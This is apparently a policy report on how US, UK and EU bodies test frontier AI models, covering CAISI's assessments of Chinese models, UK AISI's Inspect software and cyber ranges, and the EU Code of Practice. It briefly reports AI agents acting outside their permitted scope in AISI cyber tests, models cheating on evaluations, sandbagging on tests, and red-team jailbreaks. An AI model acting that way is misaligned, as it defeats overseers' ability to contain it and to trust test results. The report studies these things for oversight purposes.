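In December 2025 CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It called Kimi the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, "in particular" in cyber and mathematics. CAISI's table only partly supports this. Kimi scored 50.5 per cent on one cyber benchmark, compared with 36.7 for V3.1, and the two tied at 40 per cent on the other. Kimi had the best score of all seven models on one of the two maths tests. The table gives no margins of error, so readers can't tell which of these differences are due to chance.

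The next assessment, CAISI (2026), was more rigorous. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, using item response theory, a method from school testing. The method assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a points scale on which a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800 ± 28, Opus 4.6 scored 999 ± 27 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260 ± 28 (95 per cent intervals). On these scores, if V4 has a 50 per cent chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 has about a 76 per cent chance and GPT-5.5 about a 93 per cent chance.

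V4's results varied by subject, which the single overall figure does not show. V4 nearly matched the American models in mathematics, scoring 96 or 97 per cent on each of three tests. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, it scored 46 per cent, against 79 for GPT-5.5. CAISI weighted five subject areas equally, so leaving out abstract reasoning would probably have narrowed the overall gap. CAISI had committed to the benchmarks in advance, but the cyber score was partly an estimate because CAISI ran V4 on only some of the tasks.

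By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, partly because CAISI included tests with non-public questions, a good example of what an outside tester can add. However, CAISI's table of scores has no column for GPT-5, and its estimate of an eight-month lag has no margin of error.

The third Chinese developer, Z.ai, did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged the model probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old, and its cyber ability to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months old. CAISI had changed the tests, so these gaps are not directly comparable with the earlier gap of eight months. The GLM-5.2 results omit ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 had done poorly.

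GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 effectively tied on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, scoring 91.4 and 90.9 per cent with standard errors of about 2 points each. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of translating code between programming languages, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0, a gap too large to be chance. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

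Other estimates of the gap are not far from CAISI's. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cites a September estimate by Mozilla of three to six months for open-weight models, and one by the research group Epoch AI of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. The trend is more disputed. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reads CAISI's chart of May 2026 as showing a widening gap, but an index from the private firm Artificial Analysis showed a fairly constant one. In its text, CAISI claims only that the American frontier tends to lead by roughly eight months.

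### An open model that can attack a network

The joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 bears most directly on safety. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5.

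Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if someone gave it initial access. The simulation had no defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, so a real attack would usually be harder. Two of the American models had completed the simulated attack in six and seven of ten attempts, but their developers can cut off a customer who misuses them, while nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have copied it.

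Kimi K3 was much weaker at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. On ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, it did not gain full control of a target in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. It scored 32 per cent overall, against 24 for GLM-5.2. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, published six days earlier, had given that model 21.4 ± 0.9 on the same benchmark. The joint assessment does not explain the difference, which does not change the order of the models.

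### Were the conditions equal?

The American models in these tests run as services on their developers' computers. They are protected by training that teaches them to refuse and by separate filters that block dangerous requests or answers. An open-weight model that a customer downloads has only the training. CAISI handled this difference differently from test to test, as it explains in the GLM-5.2 report.

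For the capability tests, it used American models with the filters switched off. This meant the American and Chinese models were tested under similar conditions, with their trained refusals still in place. But ordinary customers get the American models with the filters on, so a company may get less help from them with legitimate security work than the scores suggest.

For the security and safeguard tests, CAISI switched the American models' filters back on and added none to the Chinese models. GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of the ten tasks that required it to develop exploits. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. These results show how GLM-5.2 would behave if a hospital or bank downloaded it and added no protection of its own. They can't show that Chinese developers train their models less safely than American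 ones, because the American scores include the filters. A fairer test would compare GLM-5.2 with an American open-weight model, also without filters. CAISI had such a model in 2025, gpt-oss, but NIST's announcement did not report its security results separately.

CAISI also ran the weights on its own servers instead of testing Z.ai's online service. This kept Z.ai from seeing the test questions and let CAISI control exactly which version of the model it tested. CAISI warned that results from the developers' services might differ, especially for security.

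CAISI seems to have made a real effort to get good results from GLM-5.2. It used the developer's recommended settings, repeated two of Z.ai's published tests to check for configuration errors, and adopted a maths prompt from Z.ai. Without that prompt, the scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower.

Outsiders can rerun most of the capability tests, since eight of the nine benchmarks in the GLM-5.2 results are public. They can't rerun the security tests, because CAISI keeps its tests for hijacking, malicious cyber requests and biology private. CAISI could probably share at least the 30 cyber requests with a friendly government's laboratory for checking.

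Irregular, a security company, also tested a self-hosted copy of GLM-5.2. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model has strong technical skills, including custom exploit development. This supports CAISI's broad finding, but Irregular used different tests, so its results do not confirm CAISI's numbers.

### Political narratives

In the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI also measured how often models repeated what it considered inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives. The test used 190 questions, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. NIST reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many of these narratives as American models did, though the underlying rates were low. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong,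 2025) gives rates of 5 per cent in English and 12 per cent in Chinese for DeepSeek, against 2 to 3 per cent for the American models.

Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. CAISI had expanded the questions by then, so these figures can't be compared with the earlier ones. None of the three assessments from 2026 reports a political score.

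Other evidence supports these results. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) had already cited data from the non-profit SpeechMap.ai showing that R1-0528 was DeepSeek's most strictly controlled version, and CAISI later found R1-0528 to be the most censored Chinese model it had tested. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that, in the agency's own tests, developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the embedded political guidance.

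The effect of language is less clear. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that, across more than 100 prompts, three Chinese chatbots gave almost the same censored answers in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin. An online chatbot can have filters that a downloaded model lacks, which may explain why CAISI found Kimi much less censored in English. Osmonbekov (2026) describes research in which two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English, and a study in *Nature* that found Chinese state media in AI training data.

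Political narratives need to be treated separately from security. A stolen password harms a user in any country, and nearly everyone would agree that it is a failure. Whether an answer about Taiwan is misleading depends partly on who decides the correct answer, and in this case a US agency was judging a rival government's narratives. The test also checks only for Chinese government narratives, so a model that repeated US government talking points on every question would get a perfect score. A foreign ministry could accept the hijacking results and still want its own questions on politics.

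### The interest of the tester

Buyers need this kind of information, but developers often don't supply it. Z.ai published no results of its own on GLM-5.2's cyber ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. Few companies could run such tests themselves, and private testers may feel pressure to please their customers.

CAISI has an interest in the outcome of its tests because it has a duty to promote American AI. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford calls the 2025 evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science" and says there is no evidence of back doors, spyware or data theft. The second point is a fair answer to anyone who cites the evaluation as proof of spying. But NIST's announcement made no such claim about DeepSeek, and the absence of spyware does not refute the hijacking and jailbreak results.

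The later reports also contain findings that were awkward for the American side, which suggests that CAISI was not simply promoting American companies. In May 2026 CAISI found V4 cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher. It had chosen GPT-5.4 mini under a stated rule, as the only American model with comparable performance and prices. In July CAISI found that GLM-5.2 withstood all the publicly available hijacking attacks that CAISI tried.

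CAISI's choice of what to publish is harder to defend. Its reports present American models mainly as the standard that Chinese models fail to reach, while it shares the weaknesses it finds in American models only with their developers. Even if every published number were right, the overall picture would still favour American products. CAISI could largely remove this objection by publishing the same security tests for both countries' models, after developers have had time to fix the problems.

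### Who changed course

The assessments have had some influence in Washington. A June 2026 letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cites the V4 evaluation. In November, two Republican House committee chairmen urged a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and high-risk infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The Department of Homeland Security had already excluded DeepSeek from civilian agencies, although it is unclear whether CAISI's work influenced that order. The administration had also considered wider restrictions on Chinese models, but Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that officials blocked them because they feared the restrictions would harm innovation.

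American companies have mostly kept buying on price and performance. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August 60 per cent of American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The House investigators found that American models can cost up to 30 times more per token, the unit of text by which developers charge. CAISI found much smaller differences because it compared models of similar ability by the cost of finishing a task, which is more useful to a buyer choosing between such models. Buyers may also take the assessments into account and still choose Chinese models. DoorDash told the investigators that it treats its models' outputs as untrusted and relies on overlapping safeguards, which is a sensible response to the hijacking results, whether or not the company had read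 them.

Lawyers now cite the findings to clients, sometimes inaccurately. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* tells companies that CAISI found GLM-5.2 comparable overall to Opus 4.6, but CAISI made that comparison only for cyber ability. The article also quotes the judgement that GLM-5.2 was "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release, so a US government test now serves as a kind of recommendation for a Chinese product.

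No one in China seems to have published a detailed reply to any of the five assessments. On 30 July the Beijing municipal government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026) praised the model's ranking in "international comprehensive tests" without naming the tests. The Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026) reported that in September Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Claude and GPT as examples of AI that could help people find and exploit security flaws.

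Z.ai handled its next model, GLM-5.3, differently. In August it published the model's scores on ExploitBench, the benchmark CAISI had used in July, and withheld the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. CAISI's report may have contributed to the change, but Z.ai might have done the same without it, because many people were already debating whether open models with such cybersecurity skills were too dangerous to release.

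No foreign government appears to have said that a CAISI assessment led it to change policy. Britain helped to test Kimi K3, which shows that at least one ally trusted the methods enough to be publicly associated with the results. The Swedish agency had its own questions about Chinese political influence in Europe and ran its own tests.

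## United Kingdom: free test software and early access to models

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 used a British simulated company network, although Britain has no AI developer of its own comparable to OpenAI or Anthropic. (Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company.) The British government has instead hired about a hundred people to study and test frontier models, persuaded developers to give them early access to the models, and given away the software its testers use.

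### A laboratory inside government

In June 2023 the British technology ministry had one AI researcher, according to AISI (2024). That year the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and told him that AI was advancing faster than even they had expected. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the AI Safety Institute to that meeting. Sunak announced the institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November, and by the following May it had more than 30 technical researchers. It became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) on 14 February 2025, according to a note later added to AISI (2024). It works mainly on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour.

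The UK government wanted influence abroad from the beginning. Its paper *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* promised that the new body would "lay the foundations for technically grounded international governance". Reviewing a year's work, AISI listed developing "a set of global standards" with other governments and companies as one of its three main activities.

The Star puts the government's backing at £360 million but gives no time period. The Associated Press's comparison with the American centre, which has $10 million a year, implies that the British budget is roughly $80 million a year, so the £360 million presumably covers several years. The October 2026 budget added £120 million, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*.

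Money does not fully solve the staffing problem. Employees below senior leadership can earn at most £145,000 a year, and some have given up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work at the institute. Chris Canal, whose firm EquiStamp has worked with the British government on AI testing, told Axios in *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* that government staff had several times left for OpenAI with two weeks' notice or less. Hiring from AI companies gives the institute people who understand how developers work, but the departures mean that some testers may be assessing a future employer. Canal does not report that any testers softened their findings. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, sold his shares in Anthropic after he joined.

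### Access by consent

UK AISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model, but the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) reports that the institute has voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies get free testing by people who can draw on secret government knowledge of weapons and hacking. According to CEPA, the institute found more than a dozen flaws in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and all of them were fixed before OpenAI released the model in 2025. A British test therefore changed an American product, although OpenAI's own testers might have found some of the same flaws.

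As a trusted partner, the institute can test models with some of the developer's safety filters switched off, which ordinary customers can't do. It also tries to break the safeguards. In the spring of 2026, its red team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The institute shares such results with the companies, but developers don't tell it how they train their models, and it keeps much of its own research private.

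In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In April 2026 UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had withheld from the public because of the model's hacking ability. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

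This privileged position turned out to depend on Washington as well as the companies. In September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. An American official said the policy covered every new frontier model. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release but did not receive Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organisations.

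Access returned after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). In December, OpenAI said that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version of its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the arrangement was evidently working again. But the interruption showed that the White House can suspend access with a request.

### How Inspect works

UK AISI released Inspect, the software behind many of its tests, in May 2024. Anyone can download the code, use it and change it. AISI's *Inspect*, the program's documentation, divides a test into three parts:

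- The dataset is usually a table. Each row has an input, which is the question or task for the model, and a target, which is the right answer or guidance for marking.
- The solver gets an answer out of the model. It may simply send the question and collect the reply, or it may run an agent that uses tools over many turns.
- The scorer compares the answer with the target, either by matching text or by asking a language model to judge it.

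The documentation gives an example based on the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to find out whether someone understands that another person can hold a false belief. In one row of the dataset, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to a pantry, and the question is where she will look for it. The target is "pantry". The solver prompts the model to reason step by step and answer, then to criticise and revise its answer. The final answer may be several sentences long, so the scorer uses a language model to decide whether it agrees with the target.

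Inspect then writes a log of the run, which evaluators can open in a viewer to read individual answers. They can repeat the test on another company's model by changing only the model's name in the command. The software can also run a downloaded model on the laboratory's own machines, isolate programs that a model writes, and give a computing task to a person for comparison.

AISI (June 2026) reports in the announcement of its Engineering Playbook that METR calls Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations and has built its own platform on it. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, dropped its in-house framework after a three-month trial because Inspect had features that "would take us months to build ourselves". More than 240 people have contributed code, and a companion collection contains over 200 ready-made tests.

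There is less evidence about governments. The announcement mentions "other government institutions" without naming them, while Cavanaugh and Camilleri list several national institutes as users. The announcement also refers to companies but names no frontier developer. Inspect can test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, but that doesn't mean those companies use it for their own tests.

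### What the software leaves open

Laboratories that use Inspect describe their tests in the same terms and produce logs in the same format. If one shares its code, another can rerun the test or look for the step where their results diverged. Inspect does much of the record-keeping that a credible protocol needs, so a small laboratory does not have to write its own software for this.

But the software will run a bad test as readily as a good one. If a laboratory removes the self-critique step from the Sally-Anne example or picks a different model as judge, the score may change, and both scores are valid output from Inspect. The laboratories also have to decide what a score means. Suppose two governments run the same cyber test in Inspect and get identical logs, in which a model completes an attack in three of ten attempts. One may treat a single success as grounds for restricting the model,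 while the other may require success in most attempts.

The Engineering Playbook, published on 18 June 2026, extends the offer from test software to much of what a working laboratory needs. It has five layers. "Evaluate" is the framework for the tests, and "Isolate" contains them safely. "Connect" controls and records researchers' calls to companies' models. "Run" gives researchers their machines, data and computing power, and "Scale" lets them host the largest open-weight models. An organisation can take one component or follow the whole design, which the announcement describes as "building their own AISI".

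This makes it easier for a government with money but little experience to copy British testing practices, and it probably spreads them further than Inspect alone would. UK AISI showed the Playbook to other members of the Network, which Britain coordinates, at a meeting in Seoul in July. At about the same time, the Network completed its first written guidance, which builds most notably on NIST's draft, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Britain's contribution is therefore stronger in tools than in the agreed text.

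Under the "Isolate" layer, evaluators match containment to the risk, so they still have to judge the risk correctly. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed in August that AI agents had acted outside their permitted scope during its cyber tests. The institute admitted it had not reconsidered its safety assumptions quickly enough as models improved. It now wants evaluators to justify internet access each time, watch tests as they run, and limit in advance what an agent can reach, instead of relying on the model to stay within scope. A foreign laboratory that had copied only the British software would still have needed to learn these lessons. Publishing its own mistake probably makes the institute's advice more credible.

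### "The Last Ones"

UK AISI's best-known test is "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack used to test Kimi K3. The model starts by exploring a simulated corporate network and tries to take control of all of it. Earlier cyber tests mostly set separate puzzles, but this one requires the model to carry what it learns from one machine to the next.

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, doing so in three of its ten attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May a newer version finished in six of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

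Ten attempts are too few to confirm the apparent doubling, since two equally capable versions would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time. The newer version also completed the institute's other simulation, which the earlier one had failed, and this is better evidence that it had improved.

Both rates also depend on how long the testers let the model work. In April they stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit, so it might have finished more often with a higher one. In July AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so someone has to check how a model reached the end before counting a success.

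The simulation can't show whether a model could break into a well-defended company. The network lacks defenders, common security tools and any penalty for setting off alarms. The testers also give the model initial access to the network, which a real attacker would have to obtain. UK AISI therefore drew the same limited conclusion about Mythos Preview as it later did about Kimi K3.

Newspapers and technology sites reported the results widely, usually with the estimate that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. The Star writes that security experts often cited the findings on Mythos. CAISI's use of the simulation in the Kimi K3 assessment matters more for British influence. The American government has far easier access to the leading developers and could have insisted on its own test, but it published results from a British one under its own name.

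By May the strongest models had saturated the institute's simulations, according to The Decoder, and UK AISI was building harder ones with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency. One of these, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. It took five months to build, and the institute expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

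AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the models ran without their cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe the public versions. OpenAI made a similar point in its reply, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the NCSC as saying that the tests don't show that a model could evade a capable security team.

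A country that had adopted "The Last Ones" as its official cyber test in April would have needed a replacement within weeks. It could build one, but many governments would find it easier to ask the UK for the next version. When tests become outdated this quickly, the British team that writes them becomes more valuable even though each test becomes less so, provided the team can keep up.

### Does Britain set the standards?

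In an article for CEPA, Marta Granados Hernández argues that London is, for now, the best place for an independent appraisal of a dangerous model. She holds a fellowship named after Google, one of the companies whose models the institute tests. She is still frank about the institute's limits, and quotes Herbie Bradley, who helped set it up, as doubting that any single outside evaluator could set global standards.

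Britain has arguably changed what others do. American companies have fixed flaws that its testers found, and independent evaluators have rebuilt their work around its software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that ten other countries have created similar institutes, often with British help. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, visited Australia's leaders in 2025, and Australia opened its own centre the next year. Some of this would have happened anyway. Apollo already had a framework and would have kept improving it, and Australia had its own reasons to worry about AI. But without Inspect, the results from these organisations would probably be harder to compare.

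None of this is a formal standard. Inspect is a program, and governments can use it without accepting any British rule about which models are safe. In September Andy Burnham, the second prime minister after Sunak, called for a "single set of global principles and standards" while visiting the United Nations. Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", even though his own testing centre had worked from a British simulation two months earlier.

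UK AISI is not independent of its government either. It is a directorate of the technology ministry, and its job advertisement *Control Red Team* promotes its "direct lines to No. 10", the prime minister's office. A similar link between the American centre and the White House alarmed critics. UK AISI's advantage is that foreign ministries can read its long public record of results on leading American models, including unflattering results.

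Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that Britain could gain a more lasting advantage from its technical reputation if the institute made Inspect the industry's normal tool and helped define requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service could then certify firms that meet them. British testing companies would benefit from staff already trained on the software, but foreign competitors would have much the same opportunity because the code is free. The plan would also extend the institute's role beyond research, so ministers would have to approve a wider mandate.

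In mid-November 2026, no law yet gave the institute a right to test frontier models. Ministers were sounding more open to legislation. In an October speech largely about cyber defence, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary", according to Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*. On 30 November, after seeing the Zero Energy results, Burnham said it was time to draw a clear line to keep people in control of AI. A British statute could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it could not oblige Washington to let an unreleased American model leave the country.

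## European Union: testing duties set by law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 obliges companies to test certain AI products if they want to sell them in Europe, wherever the companies have their headquarters, whereas Britain's testers depend on an invitation. The Act contains hardly any test methods. Private standards bodies are responsible for writing the details for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses borrowers. For the most capable general-purpose models, the details are in a code of practice that outside experts drafted for the European Commission. The law therefore creates a large demand for test methods, many of which may come from outside Europe.

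### How a European standard gets legal force

Article 9 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to test it against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance. Article 15 requires the system to be suitably accurate, robust and secure. A company that makes CV-screening software must therefore measure the software's accuracy, but the Act doesn't specify which applicants to test it on, which measure to use or what score is good enough.

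Harmonised standards are meant to fill in these details. The Commission first sends a formal request to one or more of the three standards bodies that EU law recognises, as it explained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. For AI it asked CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and for electrotechnical standards, whose joint committee JTC 21 writes the drafts. National standards bodies comment and vote on each draft at the enquiry stage, and normally vote again on the final text. After publication, the Commission checks whether the standard accurately reflects the Act. If it does, the Commission lists it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

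That listing gives companies a "presumption of conformity". A regulator must assume that a company following the standard complies with the articles the standard covers, unless there is reason to conclude otherwise. A company may ignore the standard and show compliance in another way, but it then bears the burden of proof. Most companies, including foreign ones, will probably follow the standard because it is easier.

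The members of CEN and CENELEC, which include the British, Swiss and Turkish standards bodies, have to adopt European standards as national standards. A standard from JTC 21 can therefore become the official national standard in countries where the AI Act doesn't apply, although it carries no presumption of conformity there.

### One standard listed, the others late

The first AI Act standard to complete this process was EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that the standard gives a presumption of conformity with the Act's quality management requirements in Article 17. An auditor can use it to check that a company has a testing procedure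 and keeps proper records, but not to find out how accurate the company's software is. The Commission doesn't appear to have listed a second standard by early December.

The standards that deal more directly with how systems behave are well behind schedule. CEN-CENELEC's draft on cybersecurity, *prEN 18282*, went out for enquiry in May 2026, more than eight months late. Its draft on logging, *prEN 18229-1*, covers the records a system keeps of its own operation. The enquiry on that draft had a target of February 2025 but also began in May 2026, more than fifteen months late. A draft on risk management went out the same month. According to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, 35 JTC 21 documents are still in development.

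In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to save time by skipping the second vote on a standard if the enquiry went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this "exceptional and temporary". Comments made during the enquiry must then wait for the next version of the standard, so the first version, which has legal force, may contain mistakes that commenters have already pointed out.

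The EU amended the AI Act through the AI Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) give the delayed standards and the slow work of national authorities as reasons for the change. The deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems to meet the requirements moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices and toys, it moved from August 2027 to August 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached*.

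The new timetable is still tight. As of June 2026, CEN and CENELEC planned to publish the logging standard on 30 May 2027. The Commission took about three months to list the quality management standard after its adoption. If listing the logging standard takes as long, companies will have roughly three months to apply it before the deadline. Any further delay would shorten that period.

The Omnibus did not change the duties on general-purpose models, but it gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, more power over products built on them. The office can now carry out inspections and impose daily penalties, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*.

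### What the Code of Practice requires of a test

Article 55 of the Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly those whose failure or misuse could cause harm on a very large scale. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must evaluate such models with "standardised protocols and tools" that reflect the state of the art, but no such protocols existed when the Act passed. In November 2024, Paskov, Berglund and Smith, three fellows at RAND, noted that the EU was the only jurisdiction to require these evaluations and that no standards existed to ensure their quality.

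The Commission published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* on 10 July 2025. One of its three chapters, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), sets out the duties on safety and security, and the others cover transparency and copyright. The Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance with the AI Act. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) notes that a developer may satisfy the Act by another method.

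Signatories must always consider four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks, and the manipulation of large populations or powerful individuals. They must also look for other systemic risks. Before putting a model on the market, they carry out a full assessment, with tests that must meet Appendix 3 of the chapter. They also run lighter tests, which need not meet Appendix 3, at trigger points they choose and justify throughout the model's development and use.

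Appendix 3 requires every test in the full assessment to have three qualities:

- Internal validity means that the result is as accurate as science allows within the test itself. A developer may show this with a large enough sample, by keeping test questions out of the training data, or by reading the model's transcripts closely.
- External validity means that the result is a reasonable guide to what the model does outside the test. The developer might document how the test environment differs from real use.
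- Reproducibility means that others can get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. An outside laboratory might repeat the test, or the developer might hand the materials securely to the AI Office.

These requirements match much of what a credible testing standard needs. But the Code lists methods only as examples of what "may" demonstrate each quality. Two developers could both comply, one by using large samples and the other by carefully reading a few transcripts, and nobody could compare their results. The Code also doesn't fix the questions, the harness or the number of attempts.

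The rules on elicitation are more demanding. Testers must get at least as much out of the model as the people who might misuse it could in the scenario under study. If a developer is worried that a criminal group could retrain a stolen model to remove its refusals, its testers should try the same retraining. They must also give the model the kinds of tools it will have in normal use, and reduce the risk that it recognises the test and underperforms on purpose.

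This approach requires a specific threat to test for. Chris Canal of EquiStamp, who has advised the EU and Britain, told Axios that researchers start with historical data on a threat such as biological weapons, then measure how much AI adds to an attacker's abilities. The method is sensible, though Canal's firm sells evaluations and would benefit if governments required more of them.

Developers also have to give their testers enough time and access. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most risks and methods. Testers should get, where appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and a view of its reasoning, along with enough computing power to repeat their runs.

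### Outside evaluators and the report to Brussels

The Code requires independent external evaluators, as well as the developer, to test the model. It defines them as people or firms with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. It doesn't specify how much of a firm's income can come from one client before the firm counts as dependent, which matters because the industry has few paying customers.

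A developer can skip the outside test in two cases. The first is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which requires it to score no more than negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks and to have no other known feature that would raise the risk. This is reasonable for a small update. The second is when the developer searched early for qualified testers, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and found none. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model is safe enough. Few organisations can test a frontier model for biological risk, so companies might use this second exemption quite often.

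After release, the developer must give some outside evaluators free access for further research, again including a version with minimal safeguards. It must not punish evaluators who follow basic rules for publishing their findings, and it can normally delay publication by no more than 30 working days. Evaluators elsewhere seldom have such protection. CAISI's agreements, for example, kept its results on American models confidential.

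Before the model goes on sale, the AI Office receives a report that explains how the developer ran and scored each relevant evaluation and elicited the model's capabilities, and gives all the results. The report also includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation. If a model cheats in 5 per cent of its runs, there is a 77 per cent chance that five random samples contain no cheating. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and with 60 that chance falls below 5 per cent.

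The developer still decides which test results are acceptable. It defines its own risk levels, which must be measurable, adds a safety margin, and justifies its choice to the AI Office. Two developers could therefore get identical results and reach different decisions.

The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Developers publish a summary of the report only "if and insofar as necessary" to deal with systemic risks, and they may remove commercial secrets. A ministry in Brazil or Kenya that wanted to copy European practice could read the Code but couldn't study a full report to see what a good evaluation looks like.

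### Who signed, and what the Commission has done since

In the summer of 2025, most of the leading Western developers signed the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Article 55 applies to any developer that offers a qualifying model in Europe, whether or not it signed the Code.

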